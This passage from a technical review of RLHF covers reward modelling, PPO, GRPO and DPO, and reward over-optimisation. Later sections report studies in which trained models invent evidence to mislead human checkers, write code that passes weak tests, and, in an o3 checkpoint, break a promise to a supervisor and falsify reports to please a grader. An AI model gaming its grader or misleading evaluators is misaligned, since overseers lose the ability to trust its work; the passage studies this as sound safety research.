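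Chaudhry also ran a version that resampled from the updated model, for three rounds in all, using the 73 puzzles that the original model sometimes solved. This recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Resampling therefore seems to help, which is consistent with the policy-gradient argument, but rerunning the same evaluation on another machine could shift scores by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points can't all be attributed to negative samples, because GRPO also resampled 300 times, used a higher learning rate and had more rollouts in this comparison.

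A study by Zhu and colleagues (2025), which Chaudhry summarises, separated the effects of training on correct and wrong answers more cleanly. Training only on correct answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but made it less likely that at least one of many attempts would. Penalising only wrong answers often did as well as GRPO. This again suggests that negative samples help largely because they stop the model from settling on a few ways of answering.

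The value of rejected outputs also depends on how they go wrong. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. On that evidence, a rejected summary that gets everything right except the denial would be more useful for training than one that makes no sense, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards both.

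These results all come from problems with checkable answers, where a rejected output is definitely wrong, whereas an output rejected in a human comparison may still be quite good. Dubois and colleagues tested methods on human comparisons, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO with a reward model raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%, beating every other training method they tested, including fine-tuning on the preferred outputs and conditioning on a quality label. But PPO could also use 20,000 unlabeled prompts, with the reward model scoring its new outputs. Its lead therefore reflects training on these extra prompts as well as whatever the reward model learned from the rejected outputs.

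## How does RLHF turn comparisons into a trained model?

RLHF learns from both outputs in a comparison, including the one the annotator rejected. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators compared summaries from several sources, including the starting policy, the current policy and the dataset's reference summaries. After fitting a reward model and training the policy on it, the researchers could repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

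### Fitting the reward model

Comparisons contain no scores, so fitting a scorer to them requires an assumption about how hidden scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards mean even odds, and a gap of 1 in A's favor means annotators pick A 73% of the time. The 82% accuracy estimated earlier for the summary annotators corresponds to a gap of about 1.5.

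The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training minimises

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Suppose an untrained reward model gives a reward of 1.2 to the faulty summary of the boyfriend post and 0.4 to the summary that mentions the denial. It then predicts a 31% chance that the annotator will prefer the summary that mentions the denial. The annotator does prefer it, so the loss is 1.17, and training raises that summary's reward and lowers the other's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.69 (one minus the predicted probability) for each. If training swaps the two rewards, the loss falls to 0.37 and the magnitude to 0.31. For a pair already in the right order with a gap of 4, the magnitude is only 0.02, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

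The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between two summaries' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every summary of a post changes none of the predictions, so comparisons can't establish whether any of the summaries is good in absolute terms. The model also can't distinguish a weak shared preference from strong disagreement among annotators. If 60% of them strongly prefer summary A because it is short and 40% strongly prefer B because it is complete, the fitted difference in reward is about 0.4, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A.

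The number of comparisons can overstate how much data there is. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, comparisons within one labelling task were highly correlated. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. Ten comparisons among five summaries of one post presumably provide less information than ten comparisons that are each on a different post.

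### The KL-penalised objective and its exact solution

With the reward model fixed, the policy π maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref. For a prompt x and an output y, this problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we write the KL divergence as the average of log(π/π_ref) and collect terms, the objective for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the best policy.

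So the ideal result of RLHF is the starting model with its outputs reweighted. Suppose the starting model writes the good summary 10% of the time and the faulty one 90% of the time, and the good one's reward is 0.8 higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes the good summary 20% of the time. With β = 0.4 it does so 45% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.7% of the time. Yet a gap of 0.8 means that annotators would choose the good summary only 69% of the time. A small β turns a modest preference into near certainty, even if that preference comes from an error in the reward model.

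Nobody can compute this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. Chaudhari and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA models have 32,000 possible tokens at each step. That allows about 10^216 different outputs of 48 tokens. Developers therefore sample some outputs, score them and adjust the policy a little at a time.

### PPO and GRPO

Each adjustment uses the policy gradient, in which the advantage (the reward minus a baseline) determines how much to raise or lower an output's probability. Without a baseline, the update would push up the probability of every summary of a post if they all scored about 5, and push it down if they all scored about −2, which would make any one batch very noisy. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) gives the policy's expected reward on the prompt as the ideal baseline. This expected reward is unknown, so PPO and GRPO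 estimate it in different ways.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Its predictions should help show which tokens made the result better or worse than expected. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token.

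PPO also limits how far a batch of rollouts can move the policy. For each token it computes ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from raising a token with a positive advantage by over 20%, or from lowering one with a negative advantage by over 20%. This makes it safer to update several times on the same rollouts.

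GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt. This suits a reward model fitted to comparisons, because comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined and subtracting the group's average removes it. But the average of a small group is a rough estimate. If the model solves a problem half the time, the average of eight pass-or-fail answers has a standard error of 0.18. Xu and Ding instead keep a running estimate for each prompt and use one output at a time. They report that this beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points over five mathematics benchmarks.

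In the usual form of GRPO, every token in an output gets the same advantage, so a low score lowers the probability of the good words in a summary along with the faulty ones, as unlikelihood training does. Training separates the two only over many rollouts, in which other summaries use the good words and score well.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They took the exact solution above and rearranged it to give the reward:

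r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, which depends on how much more likely the policy makes each output than the starting model does. Z(x) is still unknown, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Writing y_w for the preferred output and y_l for the rejected one, the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy itself:

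−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting, much as models did under methods that reversed the loss on bad outputs.

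Suppose that many annotators judge a pair of 48-token summaries, 82% prefer the same one, and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the odds between the two summaries have shifted by a factor of about four million. Raising the probability of every token in the preferred summary by 17% and lowering the probability of every token in the rejected one by 15% would be enough. Because the loss depends only on the ratio, it can also fall while both summaries become less likely, as long as the rejected summary's probability falls by a larger factor.

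Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue in its original experiments, which used models with up to 6 billion parameters. It is also much simpler to run. But DPO learns only from the pairs it is given, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new outputs as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO got worse with longer training on summarisation, so the paper gives DPO's score after 100,000 samples and PPO's after 300,000.

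### How much training one comparison supports

Scheurer and colleagues objected that a comparison provides little information, and on their own data it carried only about 0.31 bits. The best reply is that RLHF can get a great deal of training out of each one. Both outputs shape the reward model, which can then score any number of new outputs, including summaries of posts that no annotator has read. GRPO shows how far this can go. The *DeepSeekMath* researchers had 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so a single pass would involve 9.2 million scores. (Their reward model learned from automatically checked answers, so even the original labels required no annotators.)

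The reward model's scores add no information about what people want beyond what is in the comparisons. At 0.31 bits each, 5,000 comparisons carry about 1,550 bits, however many outputs the reward model scores. But the reward model starts from a language model that already represents many features of summaries, so the comparisons mainly have to indicate which of those features people care about. The reward model that Scheurer and colleagues trained on 5,000 comparisons predicted an annotator's choice 73% of the time, about as well as another annotator would have (70%).

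A written comment contains more information than a comparison, but it applies to only one summary. Turning the comment into a corrected summary gives the model one new example to imitate, while a reward model fitted to comparisons can score every rollout. Counting bits per label therefore understates what comparisons can do in RLHF. This advantage comes from having a reusable scorer, which developers can also fit to written feedback, and it lasts only while the scores remain accurate for the outputs the policy has learned to produce.

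### Why the optimisation is difficult

PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. If each has 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes, and training takes considerably more. GRPO saves 14 gigabytes of weights by dropping the critic but, as Lambert notes, it usually draws far more samples per prompt. Direct preference optimisation needs only the policy and the starting model.

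Results also depend heavily on the settings. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, compared two ways of choosing mathematics problems in 168 training runs, varying the learning rate and how each batch divided its rollouts among problems. The two methods worked best with different learning rates and opposite kinds of batch, and changing either setting could change which method appeared better. A comparison of training methods that uses only one learning rate and one kind of batch may therefore mostly measure which method suits those settings.

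GRPO has a further problem when the reward is simply pass or fail, because a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G answers is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With a success rate of 0.01 and groups of eight, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.99^8, or about 92%. The table gives the percentage of groups that produce no update.

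| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 92 | 85 |
| 5% | 81 | 66 | 44 |
| 10% | 66 | 43 | 19 |
| 25% | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.8 | 0.003 |

The figures are the same for success rates of 99%, 95% and so on, so the problem returns once the model has mastered a prompt. At a success rate of 1%, larger groups barely help if the number of rollouts stays the same. Groups of eight yield 9.7 useful groups per 1,000 rollouts, and groups of sixteen yield 9.3.

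This happens often in practice. Koyluoglu had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of the problems, the eight attempts were either all right or all wrong. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on another set of problems, and only 45.8% of the groups generated during training gave any signal.

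*DAPO* (2025) introduces dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and generates more until the batch is full. The paper reports that this method reaches the same performance in less time. In Ellison and colleagues' version of the test, dynamic sampling raised accuracy from 37.7% to 38.5% but generated 48% more groups per update. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling limited accuracy later in training. Its explanation is that the method may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the bad ones. That doesn't fit the published rule, because *DAPO* drops whole groups.

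Predicting which prompts will give mixed results before generating any responses seems more efficient. Koyluoglu sorted problems by how often the untrained model had solved them, then kept updating an estimate of how varied the rewards in each category were. *DAPO*'s method needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as Koyluoglu's to reach the same accuracy. But no way of choosing prompts can produce an update from a problem the model never solves, and a written critique may help most with those problems.

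RLHF mostly avoids these empty groups, because a reward model gives graded scores. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight summaries whose rewards differ by a hundredth of a point produce advantages as large as eight whose rewards differ by several points. If the small differences are just errors in the reward model, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

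### Fewer labels through better comparisons

Most RLHF experiments leave the choice of comparisons largely to chance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested how much better RLHF could do with the same number of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. For their baseline, offline RLHF, they collected every comparison on outputs from the starting model, fitted a reward model and then trained the policy.

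The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so people always compared outputs that the current policy might produce. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. This version sets each output's training signal to the predicted chance that it would beat the other output, minus one half. An output with an 80% chance of winning gets +0.3, and the other gets −0.3. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate, which fits the earlier evidence that lowering the probability of outputs is the less stable part of training.

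The full method also chose which outputs to compare. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every pair. The algorithm then requested a judgement on the pair where their predictions varied most. If all 100 networks predicted even odds, the variance was zero and the algorithm skipped the pair, because the answer would be essentially random and add little information. For a prompt asking whether a remark was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

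With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000, a measured gain in data efficiency of more than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with 1 million comparisons matching 1 billion. They got this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it, by a factor of 5 for the new method and 5,000 for offline RLHF. The projection therefore assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

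Even the tenfold gain was measured with choices from a simulator, not human annotators. The simulator was a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It generated choices using the Bradley–Terry model, the same assumption built into the reward model being trained, and was also used to judge the final results. Real annotators get tired, share biases and disagree about what matters, so the gain with people could well be smaller. Offline RLHF is also a fairly weak baseline, since developers often collect fresh comparisons as the model improves. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

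The experiment supports keeping a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online directly from the choices, without a reward model. Their best version was only somewhat better than offline RLHF and fell well short of the online method with a reward model. We would expect this if much of a comparison's value comes from training a reward model that can score further outputs.

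Using the method with people would require annotators to answer in small batches, about 310 for 20,000 comparisons, with training paused during each one. The contracts Lambert describes deliver data weekly. But the method could save a lot of annotation time. At the pace of the summary annotators, 20,000 comparisons take about 340 hours, in which the same people could write about 6,700 comments. To compete with offline RLHF on 200,000 comparisons, language feedback could use about 67,000 comments for the same annotation time.

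## Why do learned reward functions fail when they are optimised?

A reward model's scores are most reliable for outputs like the ones people compared. Training moves the policy away from those outputs and towards whatever scores highest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation therefore changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

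### Selecting for errors

Even without extrapolation, choosing outputs by their scores favours those whose scores are too high. Suppose a score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring output out of 100 will score about 3.5 above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above the mean, with error making up the difference.

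Under these assumptions, though, optimising the score further never makes the outputs worse, because half of every increase reflects a real improvement in quality. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to grow as the outputs become more unusual. For example, suppose annotators prefer summaries of the boyfriend post that mention his earlier denial. Mentioning it takes extra words, so the preferred summaries are longer on average, and the reward model may learn to reward length. Length predicts the annotators' preferences well enough on the training data, but a policy can also lengthen a summary by repeating itself, and a reward model that has seen few padded summaries may score them highly.

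*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) found that longer outputs accounted for most of the improvement in reward in the three settings it studied. A reward that measured only length reproduced most of RLHF's improvements over supervised fine-tuning. The evaluations used to measure those improvements presumably favoured length too, which makes this kind of error easy to miss.

Other features can cause the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

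### The over-optimisation laws

Tracking the decline in quality with human annotators would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each pair of outputs, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

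The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward, R, closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement early on, and β is how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that rate.

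For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. In practice few people would go that far, because the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, grows slowly with n. Taking the best of 1,000 outputs gives a d of 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives only 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

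For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is β × d. The gain disappears at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times as far. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an illustration. KL divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
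| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Stopping at 9 nats, less than half the divergence at the peak, still gives 94% of the maximum gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping somewhat early. But the formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

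Larger proxy reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, but β fell steadily. Small changes in β have a large effect because it is inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best possible gain from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold reward, while a single pass over four times as many improved it substantially. The 5,000 comparisons that Scheurer and colleagues collected are above this threshold, although the threshold may well differ between tasks.

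A larger policy did not over-optimise faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

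The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and its judgement was correct by definition. Human annotators' labels also differ from what people want, and the two formulas don't account for that difference.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

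As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell. With looser constraints, the models often did best after seeing only 25% of the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, probably because its loss sets a fixed target for the gap between the two outputs, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favour either formula.

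Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. Nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so it is the same for a policy that gives them 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and the third response 98%. With real language models, nearly every possible output is like the third response in that nobody has judged it.

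The problem is also hard to detect from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implied rewards predicted preferences had little or no relationship to how often its summaries won. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, so length was not the only feature responsible.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

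√min(log M, K).

The argument treats optimisation as choosing the best output from a pool. If the outputs' rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N is about σ√(2 ln N) above average. A KL budget of K nats is enough to choose the best of about e^K outputs, which gives a gain of about σ√(2K). In this model, M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and provide no information about the rest, so the data limit the gain to about σ√(2 ln 2M). The lower of the two limits applies.

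If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which multiplies the gain by √2 (about 1.4). The divergence budget should also grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The factor of 1.4 applies when every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The full theory replaces M, the number of comparisons, with pM, where p is the share of outputs that are plausible answers to a given prompt. If p is 1%, a thousand comparisons count as ten, and increasing the number to a million roughly doubles the gain. Additional comparisons therefore help more when they transfer poorly between prompts.

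To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold reward each could achieve on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain from best-of-n sampling, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

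There is therefore strong evidence for diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, though the larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. The fitted curves also include an intercept, so the measured gains need not grow by the theoretical factor. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The benefit of more comparisons may come largely from a greater variety of prompts.

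The experiments used no human labels and trained no policies. They reweighted or selected outputs from a fixed model, up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats for best-of-n. PPO uses much more KL divergence for a similar improvement, so developers can't simply set a PPO run's KL budget to log M.

If the law is roughly right, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 would raise the achievable reward by only about 11%. So a method that needs only a tenth as many labels might not produce a much better model when given the full set. This applies only loosely to the online method of Asghari and colleagues, because the theory assumes that the choice of which outputs to compare doesn't depend on their rewards.

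### Remedies that keep a scalar reward

Since the gold reward rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. *Constrained PPO*, a method from Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), is meant to do this automatically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version in which developers first train a policy without a KL penalty and plot its gold reward to find the peak. They then train again with an adjustable weight that holds the policy near that point. This takes an extra training run and enough gold scores to locate the peak, and those scores would be expensive if they came from people.

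Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds cover equal distances, and α and β stay the same in every round, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the worked example, reaching d = 4.5 in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. The formula also implies that k rounds would multiply the best possible gain by k. That can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail when the rounds become very short. They did not test the law with repeated rounds.

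Ensembles require no new labels. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and distrust outputs on which the models disagree. Suppose five reward models score a padded summary at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and a better summary at 2.3, 2.4, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.3. The padded summary has the higher average, at 2.6 against 2.3, because one model badly overrates it. Using the lowest score instead puts the better summary ahead, by 2.2 to 1.9. Subtracting half the variance from each average also puts it ahead, by 2.3 to 1.9.

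*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three ways of combining five small reward models. It used a larger reward model as the gold standard and, in some tests, reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold-standard reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Simple averaging still over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not.

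With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly. So the KL penalty seems more useful with an ensemble than alone.

Running five reward models takes more computation, but a design that needs less may work nearly as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one model that had three output layers, and the two designs reached similar gold rewards.

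Ensembles can correct only errors that their members do not share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles left some exploitable errors, because all their members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, its independent errors average out, but the policy still converges to the one that best satisfies the shared bias. For example, if every reward model in an ensemble has learned that longer summaries are better, they will all overrate a padded one.

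### When people approve wrong answers

Some shared errors come from the annotators. If people are more likely to approve a confident wrong answer than a hesitant one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward false confidence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each one.

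Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on two learned rewards, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. The false approval rates below cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

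| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused the problem.

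How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is less clear. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and reran one of its question-answering experiments. The code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. When they reproduced the original set-up, the trained policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. Under those conditions, the policy could learn to make its answers sound right, but it had little way of learning which answers were correct.

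With a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the older model or the other settings. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations.

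Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many developers have to shorten inputs, and that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable way to represent weak supervision, but it differs from the standard, harmless set-up they claimed to study in the original paper. The experiments are good evidence that RLHF can teach persuasion when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine the correct answer, but poor evidence of how often this happens when both have the relevant information.

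### Training a model to aim at its grader

The laws of Gao and colleagues describe policies that stumble on errors in the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might fail for policies that could deliberately manipulate it, but considered the models of 2022 too weak for that. More capable models can reason about how a grader will score their output. (A grader here is any process that assigns the reward, including a reward model or a set of automatic tests.)

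A policy that tries to satisfy its grader is hard to tell apart from one that tries to do what its developers want, because both produce the same outputs whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one kind of behaviour and company leaders who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the two copies then behaved differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preference had more influence.

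Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most tests, but models trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four coding tests. They then applied it to four checkpoints, without safety training, from OpenAI's reinforcement learning run for o3. On harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence grew during the run. Preferences between the other parties changed much less.

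In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the company's leaders wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke its promise.

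These checkpoints are not the released o3, and the documents may have changed other things about the model besides its beliefs about its grader. The increase was less clear in two of the four main coding tests. The grader in the documents scored verifiable coding tasks, so the results apply less directly to reward models fitted to human comparisons. Still, general obedience does not easily explain the growing gap, because the gap appeared mainly when the grader was one of the parties.

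Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training data would remove the tendency to follow a grader's preferences, since a model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences will keep earning high rewards. Learning to cheat on tests appears to strengthen the tendency. They compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that outside researchers had trained to exploit its tests. On one coding-style choice, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

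## How does a model learn from its own outputs rewritten after feedback?

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the method that Scheurer and colleagues proposed, trains a model without optimising a reward. Comments go in, rewritten outputs come out, and the model learns to imitate the rewrites:

1. A model writes an output for a prompt.
2. A person comments on the output.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the output and the comment, and writes several refinements.
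4. A scorer picks the refinement that best follows the comment.
5. The developers fine-tune the model on the prompt and the chosen refinement.

For the post about the boyfriend, the first summary leaves out his earlier denial, the commenter asks for it, and the refinement includes it. In the last step, the model learns to produce the refinement from the post alone, so the fine-tuned model needs no comments when someone uses it. But the training example leaves out the faulty summary and the reason for the change. It looks just like an example with a summary that a person wrote from scratch, so ILF is supervised fine-tuning with a different way of obtaining the targets.

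In the summarisation experiments, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models wrote both the first summaries and the refinements. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for that model, so GPT-3 was fine-tuned instead, on outputs that weren't strictly its own.

### Importance sampling from an ideal distribution

The derivation starts from an ideal distribution over outputs. For a post c, it gives each possible summary x₁ a probability that rises with its quality:

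p*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp(β R(x₁, c))

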